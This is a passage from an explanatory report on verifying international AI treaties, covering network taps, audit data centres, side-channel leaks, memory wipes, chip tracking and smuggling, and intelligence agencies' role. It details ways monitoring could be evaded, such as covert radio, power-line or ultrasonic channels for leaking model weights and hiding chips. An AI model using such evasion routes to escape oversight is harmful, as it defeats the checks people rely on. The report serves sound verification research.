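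2. Both sides reveal their numbers.
3. The device compares the numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

If the Prover picks 0110 and the Verifier picks 1011, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random, and the commitments stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The generators prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not have to wait for them. Both sides watch the outgoing traffic through splitters to check that the warden used the right numbers.

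The warden also keeps a table of the original port numbers so that replies reach the right computer. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing. A separate processor hashes the contents, and the hashes leave through a re-sender that belongs to the Prover.

The Prover also has to make sure that each hash covers enough text, or the Verifier could guess the text by hashing every possibility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, that is enough to guess almost any passage of up to

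log₁₀₀₀(5.2 × 10²⁰) ≈ 7 tokens.

They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering many packets with one hash. One hash per 100 packets would remove the problem.

If the device works as designed, the Verifier gets a record of everything that passed through it, and the Prover can confirm that the Verifier received only hashes. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. The design does not limit hidden messages sent into the data centre, and it leaves more room for them in the model's answers, which still have to be checked by exact recomputation. It also assumes that data cannot leave the building any other way, whether by cable, radio or any other physical signal.

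Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated it in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. The simulation's speed is a poor guide to what dedicated hardware could do, and other researchers have already built a warden for 100-gigabit links by reprogramming a network switch. But that warden had a single owner who trusted it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, which specialists would then have to try to break.

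### A shared data centre in a neutral country

In 2025, Harack and colleagues suggested a different place for the audits, a data centre that the two rival states would build together in a neutral country. Both states would inspect, guard and monitor it. The Prover would send the challenged data there in encrypted form. Computers there would check the data against the earlier commitments, run the Verifier's tests, give both sides the results and delete the data.

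This plan relies on confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that hides data from the machine's operator and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. It has an important advantage over cross-checked computers because the Verifier can keep parts of its tests secret. In Cankaya's design, the Prover must approve the screening software and run it on its own computer, so the Prover could practise cheating against a copy of it.

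The disadvantage is that both states would have to trust the chip that provides the feature. Harack and colleagues themselves argue that nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip, and they warn that someone with physical access might defeat confidential computing. For network equipment, they mention cross-checking as an alternative, in which two or three independently designed systems would produce the same commitments and any mismatch would raise an alarm.

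The states would also have to choose where to run the audits. With an audit environment in every data centre, not even encrypted secrets have to leave the site, but each environment is another place where secrets could leak. One neutral site is easier to guard, but it would hold both states' secrets in one place. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers there if someone attacked the site to steal the data. Cankaya leans towards local audits but leaves the question open.

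Human assessors could also work at a neutral site to settle disputes that software cannot. They would examine the data and report only whether the Prover had complied. Because they would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider banning them from working for governments or AI companies for some years afterwards or, in an extreme case, having them live in isolation.

They believe construction could start at once, but admit that the security problems have no publicly known solution. For instance, if the building has no outside connections, it is unclear how the two states would receive reports from its monitoring equipment. They think AI verification depends heavily on whether such a data centre is feasible.

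### Trusting the building instead of the chip

Splitters and cross-checks protect only the data that pass through them. If a technician runs an extra cable around a tap, or a guard carries a memory stick out of the audit room, the comparisons will still show no discrepancy. Reducing the two states' need to trust chips therefore makes them depend more on the people and procedures that control the building.

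Cankaya therefore wants constant monitoring of the perimeter, the cables, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Inspectors would check the splitters, sensors and seals at random. The Prover could insist that inspectors work in teams, come from different backgrounds and watch one another, in case the Verifier has recruited one of them.

States have accepted intrusive arrangements before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that states let foreign inspectors and equipment come close to sensitive information. The strongest of these verification systems had no known major failures. But the inspectors of US and Soviet weapons mostly made simple measurements, while an audit computer would process the secrets themselves.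 Baker also expects governments to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI as long as they consider it less urgent than nuclear weapons. Harack and colleagues note that hiding a transmitter has become easier since the Cold War, because electronics have shrunk and a small drone could carry one into a building.

An attacker could also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya replies that the attack would still have to get past every layer of defence each time. For example, a Prover that disabled a tap would have to produce believable hashes in place of the tap's and later supply data to match them. This argument is good against repeated cheating but weaker against a single theft by a Verifier that no longer cares whether the agreement survives.

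Cankaya is open about how much of the physical side is missing. He has not worked out:

- how to install the taps and audit computers so that neither side can tamper with them in the process;
- how to supply them with power, although whoever controls the supply could switch them off, and a power cable can also carry signals;
- which device should feed data into the audit environment, since it has to send the light before a splitter can copy it to all the computers;
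- where the Verifier's receiving equipment should stand, and how to protect the link to it;
- how an alarm could reach the Verifier reliably from a building that the Prover controls.

He calls his analysis of possible attacks underdeveloped and asks security specialists for help. Some of these problems may have ordinary engineering solutions, but the nuclear researchers left similar ones unsolved for a device with only 500 parts. The parties to an AI agreement would have to solve them for every data centre it covered.

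## What could the taps miss?

A tap records only the data that crosses its cable. A Prover that wants to hide work could run it in a monitored data centre and get the results out some other way, or run it on undeclared chips.

### Unmonitored ways out of the building

A working computer gives off radio waves, heat and sound, and draws a varying amount of power. Anyone who can control one of these effects at one end and measure it at the other can send a message. Security researchers call such an unintended path a side channel. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works, covers the main kinds:

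- **Radio.** Circuits give off weak radio signals as they switch. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete.
- **Electricity.** Power cables can carry data as well as power, as some household internet adapters show. Metal pipes and the cooling water inside them also conduct signals.
- **Sound.** Ultrasound travels through air, and much better through metal and water. Laboratory devices have sent 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel.
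- **Light.** A glass fibre thinner than a millimetre can be hard to find inside another object. A permitted fibre could also carry extra wavelengths that the tap does not record.
- **People.** Somebody could carry a memory stick out of the building.

Permitted traffic can also carry hidden messages in spare header fields or in the timing of packets. The gateway device is meant to remove these messages.

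### Blocking the signal and drowning it out

A formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, limits how much any of these paths can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

C is the highest possible rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range the signal can use, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. A Verifier can therefore reduce the leak by narrowing the frequency range, weakening the signal or adding noise.

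Power cables show how this works. A good filter removes fast signals but has to let slow ones through, along with the power itself. Suppose that it leaves a range of 10,000 hertz. If the hidden signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, one cable can carry

10,000 × log₂(101) ≈ 66,600 bits per second.

If the Verifier adds enough noise to make the signal 100 times weaker than the noise, the limit falls to

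10,000 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 144 bits per second.

A unit of eight server racks has about 64 such cables, so its total drops from 4.3 million bits per second to about 9,200. MIRI expects a well-designed noise source to reduce this further, to tens of bits per second on each cable.

Noise would normally also make it harder for the Verifier to notice a hidden signal, but the Verifier knows the exact pattern of its own noise and can subtract it from its sensor readings. The Prover cannot do this because it cannot predict the pattern.

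For the other paths, MIRI suggests simple barriers. A sheet-metal enclosure around the racks, with bends in the openings for air and cables, would absorb most radio waves and ultrasound. Spacing the racks apart and setting them on soft mounts would stop vibrations. The cooling water could fall through open air into a transparent tank, which would interrupt sound and expose any cable hidden in the pipe. Inspectors would also take some machines apart to look for hidden transmitters.

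MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, excluding the cost of guards and inspections. That is 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the roughly $32 million that the racks themselves cost. Taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time, and the survey does not settle whether even this would expose the best-hidden devices. The design is based on three weeks of research, and MIRI expects governments to want a prototype and a serious attempt to defeat it before they rely on it.

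### Why a small leak may be acceptable

MIRI aims to keep total leakage to a few kilobits (thousands of bits) per second. Stopping every leak would be far more expensive, because some signals get through almost any barrier. For example, slow magnetic fields can pass through metal. In the fastest such experiment that MIRI cites, researchers sent only 100 bits per second through a thin sheet of aluminium. A Verifier that only wants to keep the total low can ignore such a path.

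How low is low enough depends on what the Prover wants to move. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. At one kilobit per second it would take

(5.6 × 10¹¹) ÷ 1,000 = 5.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or almost 18 years, to leave. Text is much smaller:

| What leaves | Size | Time at one kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 1 terabyte | about 250 years |
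| Model with 70 billion weights | 70 gigabytes | almost 18 years |
| A 300-page book | 600 kilobytes | 80 minutes |
| A ten-page report | 20 kilobytes | under 3 minutes |

The limit would therefore prevent anyone from stealing a large model, training a large model together on chips at different sites by ordinary methods, or running a large secret chatbot service. If each token takes 17 bits, enough to distinguish about 130,000 tokens, one kilobit per second is about 59 tokens per second. The 256-chip unit in Cankaya's traffic estimate generates about 385,000 tokens per second.

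However, the Prover may need only the best of those tokens. A secret model could work for a month on a weapon design or attack software and send out a short final answer. No practical limit on leaks would stop a message that short, so for such work the Verifier has to rely on detecting the computation.

Leaks also add up across a site, because MIRI's limit applies to each enclosure. A data centre with 200,000 chips would need about 350 enclosures if each held eight racks of 72 chips. If every enclosure leaked a kilobit per second and the outer walls stopped none of it, the 70-billion-weight model could leak out in less than three weeks. An agreement would have to set a limit for the whole site.

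### Checking that a machine's memory is empty

A slow leak is more useful to a Prover that can build up secret data inside its machines over many months. Cankaya therefore includes memory wiping among the additional defences in his system. The Verifier does not have to trust the machine to erase itself, because it can make the machine fill its memory with something else. Amodo Design has tested a method for this, which samdorey describes for the firm in *Memory Wipes*:

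1. The Verifier sends the machine a short random number.
2. From this number the machine calculates a long series of values, each one a hash of earlier ones, and writes them into its memory until the memory is full.
3. The Verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and sets a very short time limit for each answer.
4. The Verifier compares the answers with its own calculation.

If the machine had kept a secret file in place of some of the values, it would have to recalculate them on demand. In Amodo Design's tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, the assumed time limit. The engineers arranged the series so that recalculating any value the Verifier might ask for would take at least 65,536 hashes.

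They estimate that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of a modern Nvidia system, not counting its disks. A daily check would take up 3 per cent of the machine's working time. With the disks included, it could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down greatly during long writes. The disk in the test had an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 170. Writing to several disks at once might help, as might keeping the data centre's disks away from the AI chips.

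The machine has to fill all its memory at once, or the Prover could move a secret file from one part to another during the check. But the software that runs the check always needs a little of that memory. Amodo Design hopes to keep this below one gibibyte (just over a gigabyte), but has yet to add the software that operates the AI chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a wipe would have to cover more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory to remove saved models reliably. A gigabyte could still hold a small model with a billion weights, or a lot of text. Network switches have memory too, and the engineers have not worked out how to wipe it.

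A successful check shows only that the memory was full of harmless numbers at that moment. The machine must then reload its model, and taps on the storage network could record which model it loads.

### Accounting for every chip

The Verifier cannot put a tap, a filter or a memory check in a building that it doesn't know about, so it needs another way to find undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes following each new AI chip from manufacture through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. This is realistic because production has bottlenecks besides TSMC. Only three companies make the fast memory that the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

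Chips sold before an agreement are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors, and international inspectors would check samples. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could also trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner does not reveal its location, however, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large sites covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

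Governments could locate chips better than public researchers can, but nobody knows how much better. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says it is hard to rule out that China has hidden 5 per cent. It estimates that intelligence agencies' past counts of secret tanks, warheads and similar assets were typically off by 15 per cent, but says chips should be easier to count than missiles.

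### What the smuggling cases show

Export controls test how well governments can keep track of chips. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, but many arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

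The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that the known cases made up between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. A separate calculation, based on the number of resellers in China and the size of their orders, gave a similar result.

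Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In another large case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The evidence is firmer in a smaller case, where a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 chips reached China.

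Evidence of chip smuggling to China has continued to appear. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a smuggling case involving 130 advanced servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). In September, the research group C4ADS (2026) found that chips were still reaching China through university purchases and transfers in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the figures alone don't prove it.

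In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years working to overcome Western export controls, through a special group under its minister, Chen Yixin (summarised in The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority*, 2026). The group allegedly helped Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips and gathered intelligence on the chip industry. The report relied on unnamed current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

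The ministry's general aim is public. Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal in April that China should wage an "anti-blockade" struggle and master key technologies that it cannot buy, as 陳 (2026) reported in *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* for a Taiwanese news site. The article does not show that the ministry smuggled anything. US officials also allege that the ministry worked with a Megaspeed executive to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, which China calls "pure fabrication". The *New York Times* had separately traced Chinese government money to data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the research available to it did not establish whether the Chinese military had used them.

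Reselling smuggled chips is legal in China, and many may sit in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare under a treaty. But the smuggling cases show that sellers can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips and, if the November report is right, that a state agency has practice in arranging this. An agreement could improve on export controls by tracking every chip and making the buyer's government share responsibility for the count. It would also have to cover other countries, because Chinese companies already rent large amounts of computing power in Southeast Asia.

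### Looking for the building

If the records do not account for all the chips, the Verifier can search for the places that house the rest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres. Some of them, such as satellites, are national technical means, which need little or no access from the suspected state.

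AI chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat, so satellites can look for the cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works well only for large sites. The table's last column adds the time each site would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
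|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | over 100 megawatts | very large cooling plant and power lines | 29 days |
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

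A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study did not include sites that somebody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding a site with as many as 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that it cannot be ruled out completely.

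Power records help in a similar way, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, so investigators can use a steady load only to decide where to look more closely. A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for about 100,000 H100 chips.

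A whistleblower could reveal a secret site that satellites miss, because construction workers, engineers and suppliers all know something about it. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the records of companies that supply the other specialised equipment a data centre needs. But a smaller site employs fewer people and buys less equipment, so a tip is also less likely.

### The threshold keeps moving

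Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because the same chips can then train a better model. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, 1,250 chips could do what took 10,000 at the start. The site would need about 1.25 megawatts instead of 10, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small.

Better chips would shrink the site further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work a chip does per unit of power grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Over three years that is a factor of about four, so the site would need only 0.3 megawatts. This second gain requires new chips, so reliably tracking chips from the factory could keep a cheater from getting it.

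An agreement could lower its threshold to keep up, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 100 chips in the shipping container could exceed the lowest threshold in nine and a half months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls.

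How much this matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. The smuggling estimate implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5 per cent of that would give it the equivalent of 30,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three months. But the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The hidden chips would also matter less as the declared stock grew. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Both points are reassuring if the danger is that a rival will pull ahead, but much less so if a single model above the threshold could cause a catastrophe, because that danger would not depend on how many chips everyone else had.

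Taps can reduce undetected computation only inside declared data centres, and even there they need enclosures, filters and memory checks. They do not help find undeclared chips.

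## What part do intelligence agencies play in verification, and what have officials said?

Intelligence agencies would do most of the searching for undeclared chips. Before an agreement took effect, they would also advise their governments on how well anyone could check it. Past nuclear treaties show how this works, but officials have said very little in public about checking AI agreements.

### Monitoring and verification

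Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring from verification, although people often call both verification. Intelligence agencies do the monitoring, which means collecting evidence of what the other side is doing and estimating how likely that evidence is to reveal a violation. Political leaders decide whether the evidence is good enough to rely on, which is verification in the strict sense.

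Suppose an agency reports a 70 per cent chance of finding a secret site with 10,000 chips within a year. One president might accept those odds because the treaty brings other benefits, and the next might reject them because a single secret model could be disastrous. They would disagree about whether the treaty was verifiable enough, even though they agreed on how likely the agency was to find the site.

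New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is an example of this division of labour. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and needed 67 votes in the US Senate. Dianne Feinstein (2010), who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the agencies' contribution in her speech *New START Treaty*.

The agencies' influence began before the treaty's text was finished. In November 2009 Feinstein told the chief Russian negotiator in Geneva that she would have to assure the Senate that US agencies could monitor the treaty. The agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement, in June 2010, about a month after the Senate received the treaty. In July her committee questioned senior intelligence officials, sent them more than 70 written questions and carried out its own review. In December she told the Senate that the agencies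 could monitor the treaty effectively, and a week later the Senate approved the treaty.

The estimate was classified, so the public learned of it mainly from politicians such as Feinstein, who was arguing for the treaty. Some senators feared that Russia would secretly build up more warheads than the treaty allowed. Feinstein answered that Russia would run a serious risk of being caught, and that US forces could deter it even if it succeeded. The agencies could judge the risk of being caught, but her second claim depended on how much cheating the country could tolerate, which was a political and military question.

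Critics also pointed out that the new treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under its predecessor. Feinstein replied that Russia had half as many sites to inspect as in 1991, and that the main type of inspection now combined two earlier ones. The old treaty had kept US inspectors permanently at a Russian missile factory. Under the new one, Russia would mark every missile with a unique code and give at least 48 hours' notice before a missile left a factory.

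These answers did not satisfy everyone. *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the U.S. Senate committee report on the treaty, includes the dissenting views of five senators. The National Institute for Public Policy (2020), an American think tank, published a piece by a former Intelligence Committee staff member who had written a classified analysis of the treaty's verification. The writer had expected the treaty to be effectively verifiable, and recommended returning to Senate Republicans' criticism of it.

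Roger Wicker, one of the five dissenters, was chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) by the time New START was about to expire. He opened a hearing on 3 February 2026 by asking how the United States could compete in a world without limits on nuclear forces.

### What agencies gain and what they protect

A treaty can give agencies information they could not get by spying. James Clapper, who oversaw all the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, said in 2010 that from "an intelligence perspective only" the country was "better off" with New START. According to Feinstein, the agencies had told Congress that without a treaty they would need to point more satellites at Russia, leaving fewer for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

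Satellites could not fully replace the inspections. US inspectors chose a base, and Russia then had to leave its missiles where they were. After Russian officers declared how many warheads each missile carried, the inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads. The random choice of hashes in an AI audit follows the same principle. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) quotes General Hyten, then commander of US nuclear forces, as saying that nothing could replace being able to look at something up close.

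Taps could be similarly valuable to an agency because they would record information that satellites cannot collect. An agency that expected this benefit might support an agreement for its own reasons, as Clapper did.

But agencies also protect their own country's secrets, and an arrangement that opens a rival's buildings to inspection usually opens their own as well. The New START negotiators faced this problem with telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test. The treaty provided for at most five exchanges of telemetry a year, and only if both sides agreed. Feinstein explained that a broader requirement might have forced the United States to hand over data on its missile defences, something the Defense Department had not accepted. The negotiators could give up most of the telemetry because the new treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile. Its predecessor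 had counted the number a missile could carry, which inspectors worked out partly from telemetry.

The same agencies may be asked to do both jobs for AI. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in response to the AI company employees' call for tools to pace development. It wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation. It also wants them to counter threats to American AI companies and help write security guidelines to protect model weights from theft. An agency with all these duties would have to weigh what it might learn from a tap in China against the risk that a tap in Virginia might leak American secrets.

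The agency may also have secret work of its own running in the data centre. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy, one cluster of chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An audit would sample at random from all of this work unless the agreement exempted some of it, and a cheat could hide prohibited work under an exemption.

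### The risk in passing on a tip

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, explains that states accept international inspectorates as legitimate, so inspectors can enter sites, check declared work and settle accusations of cheating. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret programme. An investigation often needs both, so the agency has to share what it knows with inspectors. Arms control agreements generally allow such sharing, and it appears to have become more common during the International Atomic Energy Agency's investigation of Iran. It remains controversial because it creates risks for both organisations.

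A tip to inspectors can expose the agency's source. Suppose an engineer tells the CIA about a hidden cluster in a warehouse. If inspectors go straight to that warehouse, Chinese investigators can look for the source among the people who knew about it, and there may be only a few. If the agency names only the city, it protects the engineer, but the inspectors may find nothing. A satellite picture could reveal how much detail the satellite can see, and a quotation from an intercepted call would show which line was tapped.

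The inspectorate may be unable to tell whether a tip is honest, and if it follows one state's tips too readily, other states may treat it as working for that state. Acton still considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification and argues that states should do it more often.

An agreement between two rivals would avoid part of this problem. If the Verifier is a state, its agency can use a tip to choose which hashes to challenge without telling anybody why. Random checks would partly hide the use of a tip. In the earlier example of a million false records among 17 billion, 3,000 random checks have a 16 per cent chance of hitting at least one, so a hit would not look suspicious. But if only one record were false, the chance of hitting it would be about 1 in 5.7 million, and a Prover that saw the Verifier challenge exactly that record would conclude that somebody had leaked the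 information.

The cover would also disappear if the agreement required the two sides to draw the sample together. And a Verifier would still have to show some of its evidence to convince its allies, or a neutral panel, that the other side had cheated at an undeclared site.

### What officials have said

No intelligence agency is publicly known to have assessed network taps or recomputation. The closest public statements come from advisers, government laboratories and former officials, and are about other subjects.

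The State Department's International Security Advisory Board released a study in November 2023 on what AI means for arms control, nonproliferation and verification. Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) reported that the board expected AI to help the United States detect hostile nuclear weapons programmes early. The board also warned that AI would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop. Both points concern AI's effect on monitoring and developing weapons, which is a different question from how to monitor AI.

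In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme, published *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). The paper recommends official talks on military AI, discussion of AI at a summit between the two presidents, and unofficial meetings with more technical experts. It suggests that the national laboratories, including Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center, help organise those meetings. Its proposals do not cover monitoring equipment.

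Several former officials spoke at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, mostly about espionage, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said US efforts against foreign spies had fallen far behind. Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's adviser on AI, called for stricter enforcement against chip smuggling. Defense One's report mentions no discussion of how to verify an AI agreement.

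David Feith's testimony is more relevant to taps, although he did not mention them. Feith is a former senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which advises the president. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June 2026 that Chinese-made power equipment, optical transceivers and servers in American data centres could be "compromised or remotely manipulated". In later testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he endorsed the principle that American AI infrastructure should contain no technology from foreign adversaries.

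Feith was describing commercial equipment, not equipment installed for inspection. Applied to a treaty, his principle would rule out any tap that China supplied, and taps need optical transceivers. But he has not said whether he would make an exception for equipment that American experts had checked and American guards were watching.

Two other former US officials, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, described the political setting in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in July. Edelman said that the US and Chinese governments did not trust each other on AI and talked only because they had common interests. He also doubted that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could keep up with the technology. Hass called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of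 the agenda. Neither discussed particular verification methods.

The agencies' silence is not good evidence that they reject or favour taps. For New START, they wrote their estimate once they had a treaty to assess, and kept it secret. Governments have not yet drafted an AI treaty that would call for such an estimate, and an agency that had studied taps privately would have little reason to publish its views on their weaknesses.

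It is also unclear who would write the estimate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models, authority over national security, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. In 2010, the US agencies could draw on decades of experience with missiles, but they would have to bring in outside experts to judge whether a rerun of a training segment could be forged.

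### Chinese statements

Chinese leaders have spoken in favour of international cooperation on AI. Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Camp and Bachman note that Chinese and American policy statements differ on how large a role the United Nations should have. General support for cooperation doesn't show whether China would accept a foreign state's network tap in its data centres.

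The April 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was about overcoming foreign technology controls and not about verification.

Chinese experts have been more directly involved. Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman and his Chinese counterpart in the dialogue, Xiao Qian, appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Edelman reported that Chinese participants worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and that people in Beijing also felt the technology was moving faster than their government could. Edelman is an American relaying what Chinese colleagues told him, so the joint paper by Shih, Song and colleagues is firmer evidence that Chinese researchers take verification seriously. These researchers were not speaking for the Ministry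 of State Security, which would probably have a say in whether China accepted any of the methods.

### Doubts from scholars and designers

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the bluntest public rejection of verification. It argues that China would sign an AI treaty intending to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write that proprietary models "make effective verification impossible". Another passage calls meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime", but they say Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote that section and they edited it.

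Dodge and Hochberg's technical argument is that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good objection to counting chips. It also applies to recomputation, which can't by itself tell a permitted use of an approved model from a forbidden one. It is much weaker against a rule on the size of training runs, because the Verifier then needs to know how much computing went into a model, not how people later use it. Secrecy about a model isn't a decisive objection either, since commitments are meant to deal with it. Dodge and Hochberg do not discuss commitments, taps or recomputation.

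They also claim that past treaties kept the United States from learning about the restricted weapons, while countries that cheated kept learning. They mean what a country learns by developing a weapon itself, whereas Clapper was talking about what inspections reveal about the other side's forces, so the two claims don't conflict. A treaty could help American agencies understand China's AI and still leave American researchers behind a Chinese project that broke the rules.

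The people who design verification systems also have doubts, mostly about whether the systems are ready. Cankaya, for example, lists unsolved problems with the physical security of his audit environment. Harack and colleagues expect severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Amodo Design says verification schemes should work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. The designers are therefore counting on help from intelligence agencies that have not publicly said what they think of the designs.

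AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, depends on verification more than any other recent proposal discussed here. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't show what officials intend. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the commentator Dave Friedman notes that the project admits in its own assessment that many of the necessary systems do not exist. He adds that each state would still have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

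The project has also tried to estimate what US agencies would miss. A reader's comment under its follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, quotes the project as estimating that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project has 80 per cent confidence in that range and assumes that both governments act competently.

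For New START, the agencies made this kind of judgement themselves, using secret sources. The AI Futures Project had to work from public information, so the agencies might know of hidden Chinese chips that it could not count, or of gaps in their own coverage that would widen the range. Long before the evidence was "unambiguous", an agency might also tell the president with moderate confidence that China was diverting chips, and the president would have to decide whether that was enough to accuse China or leave the treaty.

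## Why might an agency refuse to let the equipment into its own country's data centres?

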